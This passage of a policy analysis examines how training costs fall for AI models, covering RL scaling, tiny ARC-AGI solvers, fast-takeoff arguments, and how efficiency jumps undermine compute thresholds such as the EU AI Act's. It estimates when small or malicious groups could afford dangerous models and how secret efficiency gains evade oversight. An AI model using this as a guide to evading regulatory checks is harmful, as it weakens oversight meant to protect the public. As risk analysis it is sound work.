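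The trade is a good one for a small group. At the mid-range prices used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $22 million. With a tenfold gain and 20% extra compute for reasoning training, the group would need 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $2.7 million. By the Chinchilla ratio, the model would be about a third of the size, so answers 30 times as long would cost about ten times as much. If each answer costs $1 instead of $0.10, the larger training run is cheaper overall only after more than 20 million answers. A company with many customers could reach that number quickly, but a group that needs 10,000 answers would save over $19 million on training and spend an extra $9,000 on use.

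The cost of use also falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.2, so the price of that score fell only by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of use generally falls 5x to 10x a year. Some of that decline comes from distillation, which a group training from scratch could not use.

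Longer answers can't replace training entirely. Epoch AI notes that more reinforcement learning has allowed models to do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of computation at use. Such a task has a minimum training cost, however much is spent on use.

### How far the gains continue

Developers can also extend reinforcement learning, using more computing in training in place of computing at use. In the charts OpenAI published with o1, about 100 times as much computing at use raised the model's AIME score from around 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from around 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that it would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times as much computing at use. Epoch AI doubts that a few points on a chart without numbers on its horizontal axis can support a firm conclusion.

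Better methods may also change the slope, which is how much the score rises with each increase in compute. Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues (2025) in which an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase as GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. Suppose two methods start at the same score and one has twice the slope. When the weaker method has scaled up to 100 times the starting compute, the better one reaches the same score with 10 times. It then needs a tenth of the compute, and the advantage grows with further scaling. This would be a scale-dependent gain, but only in the compute for reinforcement learning. That was about 5% of the total for R1, so even a very large gain would have reduced the total only slightly.

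*CoScale-RL* summarises another result from the same experiments, that the final accuracy of a run is predictable from part of its reward curve (*CoScale-RL*, 2026). The curve that Khatri and colleagues proposed has the form

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘᵢ𝒹/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the score after spending compute *C* on reinforcement learning, *R*₀ is the score at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises. Other researchers model the score as a straight line in the logarithm of compute, with no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both forms fit the data closely. The two forms' predictions were highly reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

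The two forms are hard to distinguish by testing at only twice the compute. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80% and is now at 50%, halfway between them, with *B* equal to 1. Both forms give about 60% at twice the compute. At ten times the compute, the first gives 75% and the second 85%. At 100 times, the first gives 79% and the second an impossible 119%. A forecaster therefore can't use these fits to predict what reinforcement learning will add over several years of growth in compute.

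Meta reports that Muse Spark's scores on its training problems also rose steadily, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* explains that such curves describe how to get the most out of a given base model. They don't show how good the base model has to be.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) addresses that question with models that learn chess from human games and then improve by reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining kept increasing the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. If language models behave the same way, a group could not make up for an ever-smaller base model with more reinforcement learning.

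## Could a much larger jump still come?

Since the Transformer, no single innovation has clearly cut training compute by much more than a factor of ten. A thousandfold gain would cut the cost of training a model that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP from about $22 million to $22,000, at the mid-range prices used earlier. Researchers who think such a gain is possible cite tiny models that solve hard puzzles after a few hours of training, and the human brain, which learns language from far less text than any language model.

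### Puzzle solvers that train in hours

The puzzles come from ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by completing a pattern or moving objects as if gravity pulled them. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid, and get every cell right. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025.

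The technology company Cognizant trained a Transformer with 75 million parameters from scratch on such puzzles alone. According to its paper *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, with two attempts at each. Training and answering together took a little over four hours on one H100 chip, which costs about $13 at $3 an hour. The chip can perform at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in that time. On ARC-AGI-2, the model scored about 17%.

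Cognizant built much of its knowledge of the puzzles into the system. The model's vocabulary has only 14 symbols, ten of them colours, and the input for each cell includes its row and column so the model can track the layout. Cognizant also recoloured, rotated, reflected and rescaled the training puzzles to give the model many more examples of the same rules. Training it to predict four cells ahead instead of one raised the score from about 70% to 76%.

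Two earlier models drew attention in 2025 with similar claims. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1 for their Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters. They credited a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning network guides a fast one. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the model and reported the results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, and an ordinary Transformer of the same size came within about five points of it in the same training setup. A loop that feeds the model's answer back to it for revision mattered much more than the two-network design. One round of revision added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

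*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's two networks with a single two-layer network of 7 million parameters. This Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a public copy of the model that scored 40% by taking a vote across 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle. With a single attempt at each original puzzle, the copy scored 29%. It reached 94% of its final accuracy after one pass through the loop. ARC Prize likewise found that revision helped the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mainly during training.

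All three models trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not on the answers that count towards the score. When ARC Prize trained the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on those examples alone, the model still scored 31%. Most of its ability therefore came from learning those particular puzzles. At test time, the model receives only the new grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose label was missing from its training. The Tiny Recursive Model also depends on labels, and its accuracy fell to zero when Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it the wrong ones.

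*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), from the company Pathway, is a better test of learning a new rule because it kept the test puzzles' examples out of training. The model reads those examples into a working memory when given the puzzle, and its weights do not change.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 | Trained on the test puzzles' examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
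| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 41% | 2% | Yes |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% | Yes |
| BDH-CQ | 150 million | 29.5% | Planned | No |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | 76% | 17% | Yes |

Running BDH-CQ takes 0.85 seconds of chip time per puzzle, which costs $0.0007. This figure doesn't include training, and Pathway keeps the full training recipe secret, so the result provides little evidence about the cost of training. Auditors without access to the weights reproduced the score, but they also co-wrote the paper.

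The model can fail to extend a rule far beyond its examples. Engdahl and colleagues gave it examples of sorting two to four coloured bars by height. It sorted five bars almost perfectly, but with eight bars it got only one answer in 24 right. When they repeated the test with an eight-bar example added, it got about half of the eight-bar answers right.

### A cheap score is not a cheap general capability

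The cost of a middling ARC score seems to have fallen several hundredfold in under a year. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training a Tiny Recursive Model on 1,280 puzzles took roughly 48 hours on four H100s, or about $580 at $3 per GPU-hour. Eleven months after that model appeared, a faster version of Cognizant's model reached 44% in 17 minutes on one H100, for less than a dollar. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a programmer's blog post, reports the same score after an hour and a half on a gaming graphics card. The comparison is approximate, because the $580 run may not be exactly the one that produced the Tiny Recursive Model's 45% score.

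A fall this large in the cost of a dangerous model would be alarming, but this one happened in a new field where few people had tried to save money and experiments were cheap enough to run in large numbers. The designers could also exploit the structure of the puzzles. Recolouring a grid usually leaves its rule intact, so one puzzle yields hundreds of training examples. This method works less well for a genome or a computer program, because changing its letters at random usually changes what it does.

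ARC puzzles also require very little knowledge. The examples contain everything a solver needs to know about the rule, whereas a model that guides a novice through making a weapon must know a lot of biology or chemistry and explain it in words. Pathway (2026) describes BDH-CQ as specialised for visual reasoning, and Cognizant says its result does not mean specialised models can replace frontier language models on every task. Even within the same kind of puzzle, Cognizant's score fell from 76% to 17% on a harder set.

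But a group with a harmful purpose may not need general capability. If it wants one skill with a clear structure and answers a program can check, the ARC results suggest that a specialised model could become cheap much faster than a general one.

### Byrnes's case for a very cheap successor

Steven Byrnes expects general capability to become cheap too. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a new kind of AI will replace language models, and that training it from scratch will take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. His reference is GPT-4, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, which costs about $44,000 at the mid-range prices.

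Byrnes begins by claiming that language models will never do some things people can do, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help. He doesn't defend the claim in the essay and accepts that he could be wrong. The affordability date does not depend on this claim, because a much cheaper method would bring the date forward even if language models could eventually reach the same capability.

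He then offers the human brain as proof that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists. Anyone who thinks a computer could in principle do what the brain does will find this hard to dispute. His next claim, that the algorithm is fairly simple, is more open to question. Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as one general learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans.

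A simple algorithm can still take a long time to find. Byrnes himself says researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about the cortex after decades of work. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that the core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years to develop. He added that the brain looks far more complex than that.

The most important premise for the cost of training is that the new method needs little compute, and Byrnes leaves its defence to an earlier essay. He bases his guess largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. He thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system with human-level abilities, perhaps over many months, but expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $10,000. Another comment on the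 essay puts the brain's computing over a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 15 times Byrnes's figure for training. That many operations would cost about $670,000 at the mid-range prices.

Byrnes also expects little warning. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, it will need at most about 30 person-years of further research, and at most two years, to far surpass people at almost everything. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing. The successor would have to learn without imitating people, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself, so most of the hard work would be over before it produced impressive results. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to train such a model. Byrnes guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody knows.

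In his later essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes considers how long it takes to make a new method efficient. One view is that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency that their data and hardware allow. The other is that thousands of person-years of small improvements add up to savings of several orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first view, and takes his modest estimate of progress since the Transformer as support, though not strong evidence. He adds that researchers could improve the successor faster than they improved language models, because each training run would be so cheap. The rapid fall in the cost of ARC scores is a small example.

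### Why a crude and costly version might come first

The best-known argument against a sudden arrival is in Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody should build a slightly worse version of human-level AI before anybody builds the real one, and that version would already transform the world. If "worse" includes "less efficient", only a rich developer could afford to train the first dangerous model of a new kind. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, a sudden leap to very powerful AI.

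Greenblatt applied this reasoning to Byrnes's scenario. An early version of the new method might need 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. With the lifetime estimate above, that would be 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $670 million. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine a half-working version with language models, which would spread the gains over a longer period.

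He also doubts that AlphaZero is evidence for a sudden leap. Programs took many years to progress from ordinary to champion level at chess and Go. He estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to get from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player's.

Another commenter argued from evolution, which proceeds by small steps. If each step towards the human brain was useful on its own, the brain's algorithm should consist of many separately useful parts, and researchers should benefit from each part as they find it. The commenter conceded, however, that one part might provide most of the value. Someone else compared the task to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine gradually, but a copy may not run at all until the last piece is in place.

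Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, many years after somebody could have invented them. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat, but no industry was spending billions of dollars to find any of these. However, some of the best-funded laboratories in the world got the ratio of data to model size wrong for two years, so money doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice an available saving.

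The Transformer partly supports each side. Its first published version already needed less compute than rival translation systems, so no version needing more compute came before it. But researchers had already been adding attention to recurrent networks for several years, and those hybrids were cruder forms of the same idea.

For a small group, the disagreement is mostly about how long after the first dangerous system an affordable one arrives. If the first costs $670 million and the cost falls by a factor of ten each year, it reaches Byrnes's $44,000 after about four years. If the cost falls by a factor of three each year, it takes almost nine. Byrnes expects two years at most, and thinks there may be no expensive version at all.

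### What human learning shows about compute

A person who heard speech at 150 words a minute for 16 hours a day would hear about a billion words in 20 years. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than ten thousand times as much. People still become competent at many things that language models do badly, so it is possible to learn from far less data than these models use.

The brain's advantage over V3 is much smaller in compute than in data. On the lifetime estimate of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the brain does about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations for every word in that example, over a thousand times more than the 2.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token in V3's training. V3's training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, so the brain's advantage is more than ten thousandfold in data but about elevenfold in compute. This comparison is very rough. Estimates of the brain's computing could easily be wrong by a factor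 of a hundred, people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and V3 knows far more facts than any person.

One of the ARC models also makes up for having hardly any training data by using more computing. That model, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, according to ARC Prize. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, but takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. BDH-CQ, which learned from a large collection of other puzzles, takes less than a second per puzzle on a faster chip.

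Evolution has shaped how a newborn's brain learns, so the brain doesn't start as a blank network either. If evolution's search counts as training, the human example no longer shows that training can take little compute. Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about how much weight to give this objection. By one commenter's figure, only about a megabyte of the genome codes for the brain. That is too little to pass on much detailed knowledge but plenty for a very good learning algorithm, which is what researchers would have to discover.

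The brain is therefore evidence that improvement is possible, but not of how to achieve it or how long it will take. Researchers have known since they first built neural networks that people learn from little data. One commenter on the essay also points out that several newer architectures, including xLSTM, match the Transformer but do not substantially exceed it. The commenter infers that these architectures share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale.

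### How often other technologies jump

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden advances, and Katja Grace summarised the results in *Discontinuous progress in history: an update* (2020). The group measured each jump by how many years the same advance would have taken at the earlier pace. It found ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once on some measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Many of the cases studied were ones people had suggested as likely jumps, so jumps are probably more common in this sample than in technology generally.

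The first nuclear weapons, which were among the ten, delivered thousands of years of progress in explosive energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar. A breakthrough in capability may therefore leave the cost of the older capability almost unchanged.

The century threshold also works better for slow trends than for fast ones. On a trend of 3x a year, a thousandfold cut in training compute equals only 6.3 years of progress, and a century of progress would be a factor of about 10⁴⁸. The ten events are therefore weak evidence of how often training costs might fall a thousandfold.

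Algorithms for other computing problems are a closer comparison. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for solving the same problem. Using 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers, they compared how the number of steps each method needs grows with the size of the problem. About half had improved little or not at all, but 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. Between 30% and 43%, depending on the size of the problem, had improved at least as fast as computer hardware.

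Progress within a family of algorithms came in steps, since an average family had about eight algorithms over several decades and only a few were faster than their predecessors. The gains also depended strongly on problem size. If a new method needs about *n* × log₂ *n* steps where the old one needed *n*², it takes about 100 times fewer steps when *n* is 1,000 and 50,000 times fewer when *n* is one million. Thousandfold jumps are therefore quite possible in computing, but mostly on large problems and only in some families.

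Training a model differs from textbook problems because it has no exact answer that every method must reach, and a new method may learn something else from the same text. Some textbook problems also have proven limits. Any method that sorts a list of *n* items by comparing them needs at least roughly *n* × log₂ *n* comparisons in the worst case, which is why sorting has stopped improving in this respect. Nobody has proved a useful limit of this kind for training a model to a dangerous capability.

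## Who can use a jump, and what it does to compute thresholds

A jump lowers training costs only for people who know the method and can make it work. Someone has to discover it, the details have to get out, and others then have to reproduce it and find settings that suit a large training run. The time this takes has varied widely.

Google described the Transformer in a public paper in 2017. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, reports that Google trained all the models in that paper on one machine with eight chips, so a university group could have rebuilt the method almost at once. Scaling it up took longer, and GPT-3 appeared three years later. With Chinchilla, the delay came before the discovery, from 2020 to 2022, and readers of the paper could use the new ratio of training data to model size at once. OpenAI released o1 in September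 2024 without explaining how to train such a model, and DeepSeek published a working method four months later. DeepSeek was a strong rival, though, with a suitable base model and a large cluster already in place.

Developers now publish much less than they did in 2017. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished innovations spread through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies, which Pilz and colleagues think is the main route. A small group that cannot hire such people has to wait until somebody publishes. Rivals can still tell from a product like o1 that something works, even if the method is secret.

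Developers who try to use a published method can still fail to make it work. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a Transformer trained with SGD once the batch size exceeded 128. Some methods also need more equipment than their operation count suggests. Sanderson and colleagues note that a mixture-of-experts model needs memory and fast connections for all its parameters, even if few of them process each token. Storing DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters at one byte each takes the memory of nine H100 chips, and training takes several times more memory than that.

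### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of a new method that everybody gets. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the richest actors can reach levels that nobody had reached before.

The same gain produces both effects. If the gain is *g* at every scale, an actor who spends *i* dollars gets the performance that used to cost *g* × *i* dollars, and an actor who only wants the performance that *i* dollars used to buy pays *i*/*g*.

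Suppose that, with the old method, training a model with dangerous capability X takes 10²⁶ FLOP and training one with a more dangerous capability, Y, takes 10²⁷. At the mid-range prices used earlier, the two training runs cost about $225 million and $2.2 billion.

| Budget | Old method | After a tenfold jump | After a second tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | X | X and Y | X and Y |
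| $30 million | Neither | X | X and Y |
| $3 million | Neither | Neither | X |

When the middle actor gets X, the richest actor already has Y. If the gain from better algorithms grows with scale, the richest actor pulls further ahead. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20x in a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32x they attribute to hardware, but improved by thousands of times at 2023 budgets.

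The lead matters less once performance reaches the point where any more stops being useful, which Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. A model that gives adequate instructions for making a pathogen is dangerous even if somebody else owns a better one. Whether the better model can help with defence depends on the field. It might find and fix software flaws before attackers use them, but even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model designed.

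### How much warning the leaders provide

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period. Governments can use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, control laboratory equipment or build defences. The period is longer when the leading developer's budget is much larger than the malicious actor's, and shorter when training costs fall fast.

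A jump shortens this warning period if it comes after the leader has reached the capability, because then only the small group gets there sooner. If everybody adopts the new method before that, both get there sooner and the gap between their budgets stays the same. But a jump larger than the ratio between the budgets could remove the warning altogether. In the example, a thousandfold gain would cut the cost of Y from $2.2 billion to $2.2 million, and the actors with $300 million and $3 million could start training it on the same day.

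This reasoning assumes that everyone has the same methods, as Heim and Pilz acknowledge in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. If a leading laboratory makes the discovery and keeps it secret, the warning period gets longer, but a discovery made elsewhere is a harder case.

An outsider that keeps a more efficient training method secret can train as if its budget were multiplied by the efficiency gain. With a tenfold gain, the group with $3 million can train a model that used to take $30 million, still far short of the leader's $300 million. It would need a gain of more than a hundredfold to overtake the leader, and no single innovation since the Transformer has clearly delivered much more than tenfold. Leaders will therefore probably still be the first to see most dangerous capabilities of general-purpose models.

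But they may not be able to tell how much time is left. Once the leader has X, a government might expect several years of warning, based on the public trend in costs. A company with $30 million and a secret tenfold gain could train X immediately, and nothing in the public record would reveal it. If the company published its method instead, the leaders could use it in their next run and recover their advantage, but anyone else with enough money could use it to train X.

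The order can also reverse for specialised models. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Training it took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousand times less than GPT-3, which would cost about $225 at the mid-range prices. AlphaFold is not itself a weapon, but a dangerous biological tool of similar size could come first from an academic laboratory that never tests for misuse. Large developers can also miss capabilities until after release.

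### Does discovery itself need large compute?

If only large laboratories had the resources to find jumps, governments would have fewer places to watch. Barnett, of MIRI, studied 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Cost at mid-range prices | Chip speed (trillion operations a second) |
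|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | $20 | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $90 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | $310 | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,400 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to divide a model's training among chips | Negligible | Negligible | 50,000 |

Half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any operations, usually because they compute the same result in a better way, so checking them doesn't require training a whole model. Some of these still need many chips at once. For example, the speed listed for ZeRO equals that of about 50 H100s.

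These figures leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the paper built on, later tests at larger scale, and anything companies found but never published. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so the totals are not the minimum that each discovery required. The number of operations used has been growing 2.5x a year. If that continues, the median for innovations that need substantial compute would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2.2 million, in 2028.

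Barnett counts innovations without weighting them by the size of their gains, so "half of the innovations" could account for much more or less than half of the progress. The innovations with the largest gains also differ widely in how much computing they took. The Transformer paper took about $90 of computing at today's prices, while the full-scale Chinchilla run alone took more than ten thousand times as many operations.

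Sanderson and colleagues argue that limits on hardware cannot stop algorithmic progress, because many improvements work at any scale. They tested several on two small models in the style of GPT-2:

| Change | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| Rotary encoding | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.5x | 1.8x |
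| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.7x | 0.9x |
| Sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens | 0.5x | 1.0x |

The paper classifies the first two changes and FlashAttention as independent of compute, but their combined gain fell by half when the model roughly doubled in size, which is poor evidence that the gain is constant. The last two changes made the smaller model less efficient, so a researcher who could only train small models would have dropped them. The results for these two changes at the larger size are puzzling, because both finished with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should mean a gain above one. With only two sizes and no run trained to convergence, the experiment can't establish how either group behaves in large models.

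Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow progress substantially. In their reconstruction, 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically, came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Developers limited to small runs would get little from such changes and might never notice them.

Like Gundlach, Sanderson and colleagues find that the biggest gains tend to need large compute, and they expect hardware limits to slow those gains. The two differ mainly on how much progress would remain. "Substantially" is a reasonable expectation rather than a measurement, because Gundlach's answer depends on an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

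Once somebody publishes a method, a small group doesn't need the compute it took to discover it. A cap on large experiments might delay the next jump, but methods already published would remain available. Barnett adds that a shortage of compute might push researchers towards methods that need less of it, which are the ones a small group could use most easily.

### What a jump does to a fixed line

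Several governments have used training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists it as revoked.

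Regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, but a jump reduces the compute those capabilities require. After a tenfold gain, a model that would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5 × 10²⁴, so it has the same capabilities but no longer meets the presumption. For example, training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times as much compute as the European threshold. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 reached similar or better performance with a third of the threshold.

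A smooth decline also makes a compute threshold wrong, but gradually, so a regulator could plan for it. After a jump, the threshold is wrong from the first training run that uses the new method.

As training budgets grow, a fixed compute threshold can cover more and more models while missing efficient ones that are just as capable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528.

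The AI Act has provisions for both problems. Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, and names "algorithmic improvements" as a reason (ai-act-law.eu copy). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can amend the threshold without full approval by Parliament. Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent (Prighter copy). The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

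As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to using these powers to update the compute threshold, although experts and governments had urged an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing press reports of an internal note, said that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but that it had set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. The amendments that took effect in July kept the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

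### Lower thresholds, capability tests and reports of gains

The obvious response to a tenfold gain is to lower the threshold tenfold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify limits on training compute. Scher's would regulate training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. Miotti's and Aguirre's would regulate runs from 10²⁵ and ban those above 10²⁷. Al Ramiah's would ban runs above 10²⁵.

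| Training compute (FLOP) | Cost at mid-range prices | Where a threshold lies |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | $22,000 | Scher, regulation |
| 10²⁴ | $2.2 million | Scher, ban |
| 10²⁵ | $22 million | AI Act; Al Ramiah, ban; Miotti and Aguirre, regulation |
| 10²⁶ | $225 million | Revoked American order |
| 10²⁷ | $2.2 billion | Miotti and Aguirre, ban |

Low thresholds leave more room for future jumps but cover many harmless projects. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP to decide which models count as general-purpose, and that Epoch AI had found at least 201 models at that level and 126 more possible ones. If the duties that now apply above 10²⁵ FLOP applied to all of them, regulators would spend much of their time on weak models trained with old methods.

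Enforcement also gets harder. Scher would also regulate any set of chips faster than 16 H100s. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, 16 H100s take about a month to reach 10²² FLOP and eight years to reach 10²⁴, so this rule makes the ban harder to evade. But it extends oversight to equipment a university department might own.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold instead, to 10²⁶ FLOP, and review it periodically. That would keep the number of covered models manageable, but after a tenfold jump a developer could match an old 10²⁷ FLOP model without exceeding the threshold.

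Testing capabilities directly avoids the problem of efficiency, but a regulator can test only a model that already exists and that it knows about. A compute threshold can trigger an audit before training starts, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Sanderson and colleagues think tests for narrow capabilities may be feasible, but see no agreed way to base legal duties on general capability. A test's result also depends on how much compute the tester allows for each answer. *Beyond Training* finds that neither the European nor the American threshold counts the compute used to run a model, although reasoning models rely on it heavily.

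A third option is to require developers to report large efficiency gains, so that regulators can adjust the threshold before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments set up ways for leading developers to share information about new capabilities, and developers could report efficiency figures the same way. But companies would be handing over some of their most valuable secrets, and a leak would spread the method that worried the regulator. The regulator also couldn't easily check the figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute.

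The report would also have to specify a fixed reference model and a fixed level of performance, because the measured gain depends on both. The AI Act contains no formula for adjusting its threshold, so officials would still have to decide how far to move it. That decision is difficult if the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP is several times the gain at 10²².

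## How jumps change the affordability date

If the cost of training falls smoothly, the affordability date depends only on what the target model costs to train today, how much a group can spend, and how fast the cost falls. Jumps complicate the forecast because they probably caused part of the past decline, and because the size of a jump can depend on which model the group wants to train.

### The smooth forecast

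Suppose the target model's final training run costs *P* dollars today, a group has *B* dollars, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years the run costs *P*/*r*^*t*. Setting this equal to *B* and solving for the time gives

*T* = ln(*P*/*B*) ÷ ln *r*

Each year, the training cost falls by a factor of *r* = *h* × *s*, where operations per dollar grow by a factor of *h* and the compute needed falls by a factor of *s*.

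This example assumes a model that costs $100 million to train, a $1 million budget and hardware that improves 1.3x a year, the same hardware rate that Byrnes used for GPT-2. If better methods also cut the compute needed by 3x a year, the cost falls 3.9x a year. The cost must fall 100-fold to fit the budget, so the wait is ln(100) ÷ ln(3.9) = 4.61 ÷ 1.36, or 3.4 years. The table adds a slow case, which uses Patel and Han's joint rate for data and model recipes, and a fast case, which uses Epoch AI's best guess.

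| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost | Years until the model costs $1 million | Years saved by a tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 2.0x | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 3x | 3.9x | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 10x | 13x | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The rate of decline affects the date more than the starting cost does. If the cost falls 3.9x a year, a twofold error in the cost or the budget moves the date by only six months. For instance, if half of the $1 million budget has to go to staff, data and failed runs, the wait rises from 3.4 to 3.9 years.

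Epoch AI warns that if methods improve fast enough, novices could afford to train a model that helps them make biological weapons "shortly after" the leading developers have one. Its 80% interval for the rate of improvement is 2x to 50x a year. In this example, the delay would be 4.8 years at 2x and 1.1 years at 50x.

### How many years a jump saves

A jump of size *J* divides the cost by *J*. Putting *P*/*J* into the formula in place of *P* gives a new wait of

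*T* − ln *J* ÷ ln *r*

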